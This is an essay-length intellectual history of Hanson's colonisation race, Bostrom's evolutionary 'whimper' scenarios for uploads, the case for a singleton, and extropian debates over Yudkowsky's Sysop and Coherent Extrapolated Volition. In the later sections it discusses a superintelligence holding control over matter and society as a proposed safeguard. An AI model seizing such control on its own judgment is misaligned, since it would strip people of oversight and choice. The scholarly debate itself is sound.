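An example with invented numbers shows how little room this leaves. A frontier colony has enough wealth to launch 1,000 seeds, and 999 in every 1,000 perish on the way. If it spends everything on seeds, it can expect one successor. A neighbour with the same technology keeps a tenth of its wealth for concerts and launches 900 seeds, so it can expect 0.9 successors. If every generation does the same, the neighbour's expected number of descendants at the frontier after a hundred generations is about 0.000027. It could keep its line going by waiting longer before each launch or by making shorter hops, but then it would fall behind.

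The pressure also affects what colonists build. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, doubling the toughness of a seed reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. A million of these tougher seeds would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones, so frontier colonists would devote up to a million times as many resources to each. Some colonists fall behind by accident, but they inherit the preferences of people who stayed in front. Hanson therefore expected them to hurry after the wave instead of "staying behind to build stable long-lasting civilizations". He compared the wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He explained the quiet sky this way, since such a wave could have passed our region long ago and missed the Earth.

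Hanson had announced a first version to the extropians list on 17 March 1998, and its model posed a problem for the list's own doctrine. Nobody in the model cheats or attacks anyone. Only ownership of the empty oases is missing, and More's spontaneous order depends on ownership. The programmer Wei Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could enforce ownership rules. Hanson answered on 23 March that property rights could only slow the wave down, so anyone who broke the rules would get ahead of the enforcers. He called such people "sooners", after the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the land was officially open. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

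Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors largely undisturbed. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. He had already pointed out that a region that restrains its own members still risks falling behind its neighbours. Bostrom's later argument for a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, depends on the same point.

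Hanson (1999) reported in *Burning Cosmic Commons* that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but a reference list that Bostrom updated about ten years later still calls it an unpublished manuscript. Hanson himself said that his assumptions were not the only reasonable ones, and that he had hardly considered slower waves of colonists with other preferences. In a restatement, Hanson (2008) said the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. *Space races*, a later study of rapid settlement, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. The long-range settlement it considers involves few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

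### From colonists to minds in general

Bostrom had begun to approach the subject before Hanson's paper appeared. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, first written in April 1997 and revised until September 1998, Bostrom (1997) suggested that civilisations may tend to fall into one of a few "tracks", courses of development that are hard to leave. He listed some goals that might define a track, including pleasure, religious experience, safety and "maximal reproduction". He asked whether Darwinian reasoning might favour the last of these when several value systems compete, and referred to Hanson's 1994 article on uploads.

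By November 1998 Bostrom was citing Hanson's race to the extropians list as an example of what a singleton would prevent, because the race would be wasteful for everyone taken together. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky, who by Bostrom's account thought the period after the Singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom wrote that several futures might be possible and that human choices made before the Singularity might decide between them, so people should understand the possibilities to bring about the one they like best.

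Bostrom put the idea into a general theory of disaster in April 2001, when he presented a paper in Palo Alto to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, and in a "shriek" it reaches only a narrow and poor form of posthumanity. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny fraction of what they might have been.

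Bostrom's main example of a whimper was evolution eroding our core values, and he described Hanson's race as a related scenario. The same paper considers the possibility that people of low intellectual achievement will have more children until the species becomes less intelligent, but Bostrom set it aside because genetic evolution is so slow that other developments will overtake it. Uploads and machine intelligences could evolve far faster. A whimper might take a long time to complete, but he thought strategy should already take it into account, because a colonisation race or an evolutionary process of this kind could be impossible to stop once it had begun.

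An appendix gives the argument in eleven steps, which he described as "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" and not a rigorous proof. The fuller treatment circulated as a draft from May 2001 and appeared in 2004 in a volume on death and its prevention.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

In that fuller treatment, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticized what he called the Panglossian view. On this view, the past gives us good reason to expect that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will keep moving in desirable directions. Life on Earth began with simple, unconscious replicators and went on to produce animals with minds, then language and reason. In the last few centuries, culture and technology have brought longer lives, higher productivity and more knowledge.

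More had also rejected Dr Pangloss's optimism, but because it encouraged people to wait, whereas Bostrom objected to inferring future success from past success. More's optimism relied partly on that inference, but his case against central planners did not, and it would hold even if all past success had been luck.

Bostrom gave two reasons for doubting the inference. One is that evolution's success on Earth may have been luck, and we would see the same record either way. Suppose life produces intelligent beings on 90 per cent of the planets where it starts, or alternatively on only one in a thousand, dying out early on the rest. If we treated the Earth as a planet picked at random, its success would be 900 times more probable on the first hypothesis and would support it strongly. But nobody can ask the question on a planet where life died out. Provided there are enough planets for somebody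 to exist on either hypothesis, everyone who asks will find that life on their own planet succeeded. That observation is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it does not favour either. Bostrom called this an observation selection effect.

He wrote that a careful study of the record's details might get round the effect, and in *Existential Risks* he called the methods for reasoning about such effects complex and in need of more foundational work. The effect explains why evolution must appear to have succeeded up to the arrival of beings who can think about it. But people could have existed, and wondered about their past, in a world where living standards never rose after the Stone Age. The progress of recent centuries is therefore some evidence about how human societies develop.

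His other reason also applies to recent centuries. Even if the whole rise had been nearly inevitable, it would have happened under particular conditions, which can change. The paper is mostly about this possibility. To isolate it, Bostrom assumed that no sudden catastrophe occurs and that evolution keeps producing ever more complex and intelligent forms of organisation. He then described two ways everything we value could still disappear.

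### The Mindless Outsourcers

In the first scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, neuroscience advances until technicians can isolate functions of a mind as separate modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. If several standards develop, some modules will specialise in translating between them.

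Uploads in a competitive market then start to buy what they used to do for themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module when they are due. It can hire a professional language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life and assets better than it could. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves. Bostrom compared them to people who knit their own cardigans, except that these uploads must compete for their existence with uploads that hire modules.

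Every purchase in this story is voluntary and benefits the buyer, and nobody breaks a rule that More or Bell would have wanted a court to enforce. Yet at the end there may be nobody left to buy anything, only specialised modules exchanging services. By More's standard, a good result is whatever individuals freely contract their way into, so it is hard to say where the process went wrong.

Minds like ours might still survive if the most efficient unit turned out to be a bundle of abilities roughly the size of a human mind. A mathematics module, for example, may work well only with a language module that has developed alongside it, and both may need an executive module that fits them. Economists ask a similar question about firms, which do some work themselves and buy the rest, depending on how much it costs to find suppliers, agree terms and check the results. Bostrom pointed to this literature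 without reviewing it, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that human-sized bundles would be the most efficient. The human mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons, whose owner cannot copy parts of it or connect them at high bandwidth to parts of somebody else's.

The resulting society could be rich and full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, yet Bostrom called it, in a sense, uninhabited. He pointed to how we treat complex things now. Most people value corporations and states only for what they do for human beings, and we close them down without remorse when they do no good. Nobody thinks it wrong to delete computer code, or to remove a diseased part of a brain to help the rest work better. Complexity and cleverness do not give something a claim on our concern, but consciousness does, because a conscious being's life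 can go well or badly for it.

Bostrom therefore had no objection to machines as such. He thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. If every human being uploaded and the uploads went on feeling, thinking and enjoying their lives, he would count nothing essential as lost. He feared a world that had great wealth but lacked "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones, and so had nobody to benefit from it. Extropians had no reason to welcome that world either, since More had included experience in his definition of extropy.

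The disaster in this scenario depends on the assumption that a network of rented modules would not be conscious, which Bostrom supported only by analogy. A human brain also consists of specialised parts that exchange signals, and it is conscious. The network would have to lack whatever makes the brain conscious, and researchers have no agreed theory of what that is. Bostrom granted that our verdict may depend on the precise nature of the complexes that replace us. His comparison with corporations is weaker than it seems, because employees exchange a few words and documents, while the modules might be connected as closely as the two halves of a brain.

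### All work and no fun

The second scenario, which Bostrom called All-Work-And-No-Fun, avoids this difficulty because the workers in it may be fully conscious. They lose everything they would do for its own sake. Bostrom's long list of such things includes humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. We enjoy them because we inherited dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but those dispositions may not help anyone in future. The fittest life may be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", spent on improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

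In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom asked how play could have evolved at all if it is a handicap. Presumably, young animals that played did better as adults. We value play and evolution happened to favour it, but for separate reasons. An upload copied from a trained adult has no childhood in which to practise. Bostrom also considered whether future minds would keep art and play as a way of showing off their quality, as peacocks do with their tails, but he did not think we could rely on it.

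### Why present comfort may not last

Bostrom argued that the conditions that can make both scenarios seem far-fetched, such as people in modern rich countries having more leisure and fewer children than their ancestors, are temporary. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly anyone does this, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an affection for children, not a desire for reproductive success as such. Those desires were enough before birth control existed. He called the present situation an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which human dispositions no longer maximise reproduction in current conditions.

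If technology and social institutions stayed the same, he expected the dispositions to adapt. People might evolve a direct wish for many descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could have the same effect sooner. His example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children each on average. Bostrom adds in a later essay, *The Future of Humanity*, that the sect kept growing although many members left. At the opposite extreme he mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have sworn to have no children and therefore have zero fitness.

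The comfort of rich countries depends on the same disequilibrium. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Around 1800 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that this could not last, because better-off workers would have more surviving children until wages fell back to subsistence. He was wrong about the next two centuries. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom puts recent annual growth at about 3 per cent for the world economy and just over 1 per cent for population. He attributes the gap partly to people not wanting as many children as they could support, and partly to biology, since a couple can have only about one child a year and a child takes some fifteen years to mature.

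Copying removes the biological limit on population growth, and Bostrom thought that an upload population could double in days or less. If it doubled daily, one upload would become about a billion in thirty days, while an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would grow by about a quarter of one per cent. Even an economy that doubled every month would fall far behind. Settling other planets would not help for long, because a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains new resources only in proportion to the square of the time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and let all of them copy freely would soon go bankrupt.

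The population cannot outgrow its resources, so if no law limits its growth, poverty will. Income falls until most uploads can barely pay for the computers they run on and have nothing left to spend on copying themselves. This would prove Malthus right, and the change could be almost immediate.

When people are rich, an evening of music costs them a little money. If population growth pushes incomes down to subsistence, an upload that spends an hour on music has one hour less to earn what it needs to stay in existence, and it competes with copies of a worker who never wanted the music. In the appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom pointed out that uploads could predict which traits would win and change themselves before anyone outcompeted them. Leisure could then disappear sooner than it would through selection alone.

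The first step of this argument is weak, because copying will be this fast only if some uploads want to copy themselves without limit. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some would. He wrote that some people alive today would surely upload if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure or hire out their mental functions if that increased their fitness. The process needs only this minority, so it does not require a change in human nature.

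### Extinct, or merely outnumbered

Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for those who keep both consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. His 2002 paper called them hobbyists. Others could outcompete them in two senses. They may lose their resources and die out, as a species usually does when a more efficient one takes over its niche. Or they may live on undisturbed, perhaps in the same numbers, but their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero as everyone else multiplies.

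Which of these happens depends mainly on property rights. If nobody can take what the eudaemonic agents own, they can keep their homes, computers and habits indefinitely. Bostrom doubted that their property would remain secure against neighbours who grow more numerous and productive every year. He also had reasons to think that the market alone would not preserve the eudaemonic type. Without nearly perfect enforcement of property rights, these agents would be in danger of dying out.

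He was less certain how bad a shrinking share would be, and his judgement hardened between the two papers. In 2002 he wrote that it "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on the details. In 2004 he called it a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents survived, because the others would "gobble up" space, sunlight and matter that could have served more meaningful purposes. He compared them to a ravaging fire, which recalls Hanson's wildfire, and cited Hanson's paper when discussing the race to claim unowned territory.

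Bostrom did not think a smaller share of wealth was bad in itself. Suppose that eudaemonic agents own half of a world with 100 units of wealth, and that unfeeling robots then arrive and enrich the whole economy. If the eudaemonic agents end up with one per cent of 100,000 units, their wealth has risen from 50 units to 1,000. Bostrom accepted that this could be an improvement. The loss appears only in comparison with a future in which conscious beings settle most of what the robots took. Someone who judges an outcome by its effect on existing people will find that nobody has been harmed, while someone who also counts the lives that could have filled the universe will find an enormous loss. Much of the disagreement between extropians and Bostrom over the milder outcome is therefore about ethics, and better forecasts would not end it.

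### How fast a small advantage takes over

Small differences in copying speed can look harmless. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how they accumulate. Two types of upload live side by side. One takes evenings off. The other never does, and makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, or one upload in a thousand. In each cycle of copying, the group that never rests grows by 2 per cent more than the group that does. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 999 and is multiplied by 1.02 in every cycle, so after *n* cycles it is

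1.02ⁿ / 999.

The two groups are equal in size after about 349 cycles, when 1.02ⁿ reaches 999. The group that never rests makes up 99 per cent of the population after about 581 cycles.

| Cycles | Share that never rests | Time if a cycle lasts one day | Time if a cycle lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | start | start |
| 100 | 0.7% | about 3 months | 2,500 years |
| 200 | 5% | about 6½ months | 5,000 years |
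| 349 | 50% | about 11½ months | about 8,700 years |
| 500 | 95% | about 16½ months | 12,500 years |
| 581 | 99% | about 19 months | about 14,500 years |

With human generations of 25 years, the process would take longer than all of recorded history, and customs, laws and technologies would change many times before it finished. With daily copying, the working type reaches an equal share in less than a year. It stays at or below one upload in twenty for the first six months, so a government that waited for clear evidence of a problem would have about five more months before the shares were equal. Daily copying is not an extreme assumption, since Bostrom allowed for populations that double in days.

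A smaller advantage only delays the result. At 0.2 per cent per cycle, parity takes about 3,460 cycles, or nine and a half years of daily copying. The outcome depends on the advantage multiplied by the number of cycles. Ten cycles with a 2 per cent advantage, or a hundred with 0.2 per cent, raise the share from 0.1 to about 0.12 per cent, a change too small to notice. This is why the few generations of long-range space settlement matter so much to Hanson's conclusion.

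The size of the advantage is an open question. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) posed it with two imaginary civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who care only about expanding as fast as possible. It asked how much of an empty universe would end up as worthwhile lives instead of fuel for slightly faster travel if both set out at the same time. The answer depends on how much speed a civilisation loses by living well, which neither Hanson nor Bostrom estimated.

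As with the bakeries, the arithmetic is the same whichever group grows faster. If rested uploads made fewer mistakes and grew 2 per cent faster, they would take over at the same pace. The example also assumes that the advantage never changes, that copies always share the original's habits, and that nobody intervenes.

### How much Bostrom claimed

Bostrom did not predict either scenario, and wrote near the beginning of his paper that it "will not claim that this is what will happen". He wanted to undermine confidence in the Panglossian view and to show that an agnostic attitude fits the evidence better. He saw no strong reason to believe either that future conditions would favour toil or mindlessness or that they would not. His more striking conclusion, that only a singleton could save what we value, holds only if future conditions do favour one of them.

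Such a modest claim is hard to refute. An agnostic could accept that the Mindless Outsourcers are improbable, or that some kinds of play may help uploads compete, and still remain agnostic. An extropian who wants to restore the old confidence needs a positive reason to expect that selection among uploads will favour conscious minds that enjoy their lives. More had offered some reasons to expect posthumans to be honest and far-sighted, but an upload could have both traits and never take time for leisure.

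Bostrom's modest claims also limited what he could demand. He wrote that even if a singleton were the only escape, which policies to support now would be a separate question, and he presented his study as preliminary. He gave no probability for the evolutionary scenarios. *Existential Risks* gives a well-known estimate of at least 25 per cent for the chance of existential disaster, but that figure, which he called his subjective opinion, covers all the dangers in the paper together, including nuclear war, engineered plagues and badly programmed superintelligence.

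## The case for steering posthuman evolution, and the extropian objections

If competition among uploads favoured minds that never rest or never feel anything, private decisions to live otherwise would not be enough. Bostrom saw two possible remedies: preventing such minds from arising, or changing the fitness function so that they no longer multiply faster. He thought that prevention could not work by itself, and that only a singleton could change the fitness function and keep it changed.

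### Why prevention fails

Selection needs variation, much of which comes from copying errors that advanced technology could nearly eliminate. An upload could check each copy against the original before running it. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Parents could screen embryos for mutations.

But a mind can also change without any error. An upload may combine modules that nobody has combined before, install a new ability, or hear a persuasive idea, and end up wanting nothing but growth. Only a society that banned experiment, enhancement and reorganisation could prevent this, and Bostrom thought such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Max More would surely have agreed, since the ban would also prevent self-transformation.

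Prevention would also come too late, since people willing to give up leisure for more copies of themselves already exist. Bostrom saw no way to remove them that was both practical and ethical. He supported prevention only as a supplement, for cases where the harm is clear and prevention would sacrifice little, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

### Taxes, subsidies and law

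Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help shape the fitness function, which determines which types multiply, as the Sunday closing law did for the bakeries. Bostrom rejected the complaint that steering would mean helping the weak and unfit, because which types are fit depends partly on how a society arranges itself. He proposed that society make these arrangements deliberately.

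He aimed to maximise the total resources of the eudaemonic agents, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. He did not want to get rid of every non-eudaemonic agent. People benefit from other species that pose no threat to them, and eudaemonic agents might likewise benefit from tireless or unfeeling workers.

A ban on renting out one's mental functions would be simple, but it would reduce output, since by assumption many tasks are done best that way. Bostrom preferred to tax the practice and subsidise minds that remain whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload which rents modules for most of its thinking earns 110 a month, that one which thinks for itself earns 100, and that both spend their income on copying. Without intervention, the renters' share of the population grows every month. A ban would leave everyone at 100. If renters make up half the population, a tax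 of 5 on each renter pays for a subsidy of 5 to each of the others, and everybody has 105. If renters make up four fifths, a tax of 2 pays for a subsidy of 8, and everybody has 108. The society keeps the renters' extra output, and the mix of minds stays as it was when the tax began.

The scheme works because a rental is a transaction that a tax office can observe. Hours of joyless work are harder to tax, because an official would have to know whether an upload painting a picture enjoys it or is filling an order, and nobody has a test for whether an upload feels anything.

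### Why the market would not do it unaided

One objection is that people who value whole minds and free evenings can pay for them, so governments need not intervene, just as they do not tax investment to encourage holidays. Bostrom raised this objection himself and gave three reasons to doubt that the invisible hand would protect eudaemonic agents.

**Property rights may fail.** Non-eudaemonic agents that become immensely powerful might rob eudaemonic ones in one big coup, through many small assaults, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected the more productive side to gain on net. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owns, and most of the universe has no owner.

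The extropians had more to say about robbery than about anything else on this list. They expected long lives, lasting reputations and competing protection agencies to deter it. They could also have used the point about unfair laws as an argument against steering, since an office that sets separate tax rates for two kinds of mind is an obvious target for capture.

The market can preserve the eudaemonic type only if its members and their copies or children keep their tastes, which may drift. If one per cent of them lost those tastes in each generation and nobody gained them, about 37 per cent of the original number would remain after a hundred generations and under one per cent after five hundred, even if those with and without the tastes copied themselves at the same speed.

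Bostrom suggested a remedy that any extropian could have welcomed, because it is a private contract and needs no state. Before making a deep change to your mind, you make a "safety pact" that gives a trusted friend, or a copy of yourself, the power to reverse the change within a set period if your earlier self would have disapproved. The pact does not protect against changes that are too slow for the overseer to notice, or that the overseer also undergoes.

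**The survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good.** A public good is something everybody enjoys whether or not they paid for it, such as a lighthouse. Imagine a million people who all want happy, conscious beings to exist in the distant future, and a fund that supports such beings. Say each pound in the fund is worth a thousandth of a penny to each of the million. A gift of one pound then produces ten pounds' worth of benefit, but the giver receives only a thousandth of a penny of it. So everyone spends the pound on something else, and the eudaemonic type disappears although everyone would have preferred to save it.

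More's standard of free individual choice does not easily handle this case, because each person chooses freely and all of them regret the outcome. An extropian could reply, correctly, that people sometimes organise to pay for public goods without a state. Whether a singleton is necessary depends a good deal on when such efforts succeed.

Bostrom then weakened the argument from robbery in a passage he called a detour. He saw no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on the same side in a general war over resources. Agents of both kinds would form mixed and shifting alliances. Advanced minds might also be able to bind themselves permanently to an ally and prove it, perhaps by letting the ally scan their motives. Coalitions would then bid for the support of uncommitted individuals, and some eudaemonic agents would join the side that went on to win. Because the commitments were permanent,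 their partners could never turn on them afterwards.

This means that less efficient agents need not die out, unlike less efficient plants and animals, which cannot make treaties. It depends on a technology nobody has, and on eudaemonic agents still having something to offer when alliances form. Bostrom still opposed letting events run their course. The winning alliance would be a world regime that enforces laws on its members, so it would itself be a kind of singleton, and it would have taken a war to establish. He thought it better to create a singleton directly.

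An extropian might draw another lesson from the same passage. If bargaining among rivals can end in a lasting order that protects the weaker party, nobody has to design that order in advance.

### Why one country cannot do it alone

A single state could try Bostrom's taxes within its own borders. The uploads in the earlier example would have 105 a month under the tax, while the inhabitants of a neighbouring state that let renters take over would eventually have 110. Selection among minds would stop inside the first state but resume between the two states.

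Take two blocs that begin with equal economies. One protects its eudaemonic citizens and grows at 3 per cent a year. The other cares only about output and grows at 4 per cent. After *n* years the slower bloc's share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.04 / 1.03)ⁿ).

| Years | Slower bloc's share | Slower bloc's economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 28% | 19 times as large |
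| 200 | 13% | 370 times |
| 300 | 5% | 7,100 times |
| 500 | 0.8% | 2.6 million times |

Bostrom expected the eudaemonic powers to dwindle, die out or give up their policies, and he thought this could happen soon if uploads copy themselves quickly. If each step of growth took a month instead of a year, growth would reach the last row of the table in under 42 years. Governments that expected this might abandon their policies at the start, so the damage would come before any rival had overtaken them.

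The right-hand column shows the slower bloc growing richer throughout. It suffers only if the faster bloc can turn its lead into conquest, or if the empty territory the slower bloc fails to claim counts as a loss. The argument also depends on how much the policy slows growth. If protecting leisure reduced growth by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, the slower bloc would still have a 38 per cent share after five centuries. Bostrom did not estimate either reduction.

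In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi discusses what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His model case is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and a band that preferred the old life could not keep it just by choosing to.

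Modern states seem to contradict this. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions appear to slow their growth, and no rival has displaced them. Assadi gave two reasons why such freedom may be temporary. The first, a Malthusian one, is that the high incomes that pay for expensive choices may not last. The second is that technology changes too quickly for selection to favor the institutions that suit any one stage of it, though selection may catch up if technology settles down. Both reasons concern the very long run, unless uploads speed everything up.

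### What a singleton could be

The whole case for a singleton is that if rivals punish any power that spends resources on leisure, the policy is safe only where there are no rivals. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

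The definition does not specify who holds these powers. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading states and a superintelligent machine. A singleton could even be a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can spot impostors, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code then coordinates action across the whole world, it counts as a singleton, even without a ruler or governing office. Advanced cultures that all came to want the same things would also count as a singleton.

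These examples weaken the contrast with spontaneous order. A code that spreads because each newcomer gains by adopting it is a spontaneous order by More's account. Bostrom also stressed that a singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy and might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

The suggestion closest to extropian views came early, in a November 1998 post by Bostrom to the extropians list. He wrote that the singleton idea does not specify which goal the world should pursue, and that one possible goal was to let humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without being coerced. A libertarian who accepts a minimal state could find little to dislike in this goal.

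Such a singleton would not, however, prevent the scenarios Bostrom described three years later. By stopping robbery and war, it would keep eudaemonic agents alive on whatever they already own. But nobody coerces the upload that rents an executive module, or the worker who gives up music to earn a living, and a singleton whose only goal is to prevent coercion would have no reason to tax either. To keep the eudaemonic share from shrinking, it would have to favour some voluntary ways of life over others. Extropians could perhaps accept the 1998 singleton, but they would have to give up more to accept the one Bostrom needed in 2004.

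He also had to explain how a singleton could hold together across interstellar distances for millions of years. He proposed sending out only colonists who have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to all their descendants. The singleton could postpone settlement until the technology for this was reliable. He regarded the problem as fundamentally technical, but it is also political, because a regime that designs obedience into its colonists is more than a light framework for free people.

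Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually. He pointed out that people have organised at ever larger scales, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and now international bodies, and the next step would be the whole world. He suggested that technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder it. Assadi objected that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one that lasted a million years would govern for only a small part of the time the Earth remains habitable.

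### The Sysop and collective volition

Yudkowsky's circle reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They worried less about slow selection than about a world in which everybody has the power to destroy everybody else. In 2001 they discussed what they called the Sysop Scenario on the extropians list. A sysop, or system operator, runs a computer system and decides what its users may do. In the scenario, a superintelligence that cares about people has that kind of control over matter itself. It lets people do as they like, except harm others without their consent.

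Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, insisted that the Sysop would not be a ruler in any familiar sense, and that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere with you could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. He mentioned a variant by Gordon Worley in which no conscious mind enforces the rule and the harmful act is impossible. He called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", since the first friendly superintelligence would decide whether anyone needed a Sysop. He meant only to show that transhuman war had at least one conceivable solution.

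Like the non-coercive singleton of 1998, the Sysop would guard against violence and theft and leave voluntary competition alone. Yudkowsky's next proposal could allow broader intervention.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed giving the first superintelligence the task of working out what humanity would want, described in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the relevant facts. The AI would estimate everyone's volition, accounting for how people would change as they learned, reflected and grew up together, and for how much better they would like to be.

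It would then act where the results agree, or "cohere". A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He also wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

He resisted programming in a list of moral principles, since a list leaves out everything its writers forgot. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" and thought they deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The system was meant to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes opposed being governed by extrapolated wishes. He imagined life afterwards as having a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, with no attempt to manage the details of individual lives.

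Max More judged outcomes by what people choose, whereas Yudkowsky judged them by what people would choose under better conditions. By Yudkowsky's standard, an outcome can be wrong even if everyone agreed to it. If people drifted by small voluntary steps into a world of rented modules that they would have been horrified to foresee, that outcome went against their volition, even though they chose each step. But applying this standard requires someone to specify what the better conditions are.

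Yudkowsky saw the danger in this. Among human beings, he wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are too fond of meddling in others' lives "for their own good". He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions. It might predict Fred's regret better than any politician could, but Fred would have no way to check. Yudkowsky also added a note saying that the text was already out of date two days after he wrote it, and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

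### What an enforcer would have to know

Sandberg used the extropian argument about knowledge against the Sysop on 3 August 2001. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, had asked what stable future was possible other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg (2001) replied, "Stable states are dead states", in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*.

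His main objection was that the Sysop is a science-fiction version of an enlightened despot. Such a despot would need accurate information about everyone's preferences, which no human ruler can have. An AI could do better only by processing about as much information as the whole society does. Whenever another part of society grew more complex, the AI would have to grow to stay ahead. Either the AI would limit society's growth, or society would end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

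He added that some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can determine whether they are dangerous. To be safe, the Sysop would have to confine everyone to things it fully understood, which would defeat the purpose of becoming posthuman. If it let people go further, it would have to accept the risk. If it then met a threat it could not handle, humanity might die out because the Sysop had prevented people from dispersing.

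Atkins (2001) replied the same day, comparing the Sysop to the American constitution, which rules out certain things without limiting what can be built on it. He argued that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex being in its domain, since it could evaluate each new thing once, store the result, and place copies of itself wherever they were needed. He thought the cost would resemble that of electricity or government today. He asked for an example of an undecidable threat, and said the Sysop could simulate anything it met that was no bigger than itself.

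Sandberg was right on the logical point. A simulation shows only what a program does while the simulation runs, and a program that behaves well for a billion steps may misbehave on the next. But competing protection agencies could not decide undecidable questions either. The real advantage of Sandberg's world is that it is dispersed, so an unforeseen disaster is less likely to reach everyone.

Atkins had the stronger argument about the difficulty of gathering information, at least for the Sysop as he described it. Hayek's argument concerns planners who decide what people should produce, whereas a rule against harm doesn't require anyone to know the prices of goods. Libertarian courts also need to know who harmed whom, but they usually find out after a victim complains, while a Sysop must watch continuously to foresee harm.

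Bostrom's tax office needs far more knowledge than the Sysop. It has to distinguish eudaemonic activities from others in kinds of mind that do not exist yet, and adjust its rates as they change. A wrong rate could subsidise minds that only imitate enjoyment. This is close to the problem Hayek described, and Bostrom's paper doesn't address it. His preference for taxes over bans helps a little, because under a tax the uploads themselves work out which tasks are worth renting help for.

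Sandberg offered an alternative, a society in what physicists call a self-organised critical state. The standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain, where the next grain may do nothing or set off a slide of any size. Disasters happen in such a society, but countermeasures also emerge, and the society keeps changing. He admitted that this model was messy and hard to analyse, and suspected that simple solutions appeal to people for the wrong reasons. Atkins called this gambling. He wrote that surviving the nuclear age so far does not show that people will survive when six billion individuals hold far greater powers. The sandpile example gives his objection some support, since the largest slides have no fixed limit. In the slow scenarios that Bostrom feared, there might be no sudden disaster to react to, and countermeasures would emerge only if somebody with power still cared.

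### A tyranny with no outside

Bostrom stated the political objection as clearly as any extropian. When one state goes bad, other states limit the damage. They may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and reformers can point to more successful countries. None of this would work under a bad singleton, where "a whole civilization goes bad". Surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanent. He suggested that a good singleton could guard against stagnation by deliberately keeping different societies within it. In the 2004 paper, he conceded that creating a singleton might reduce other risks but raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

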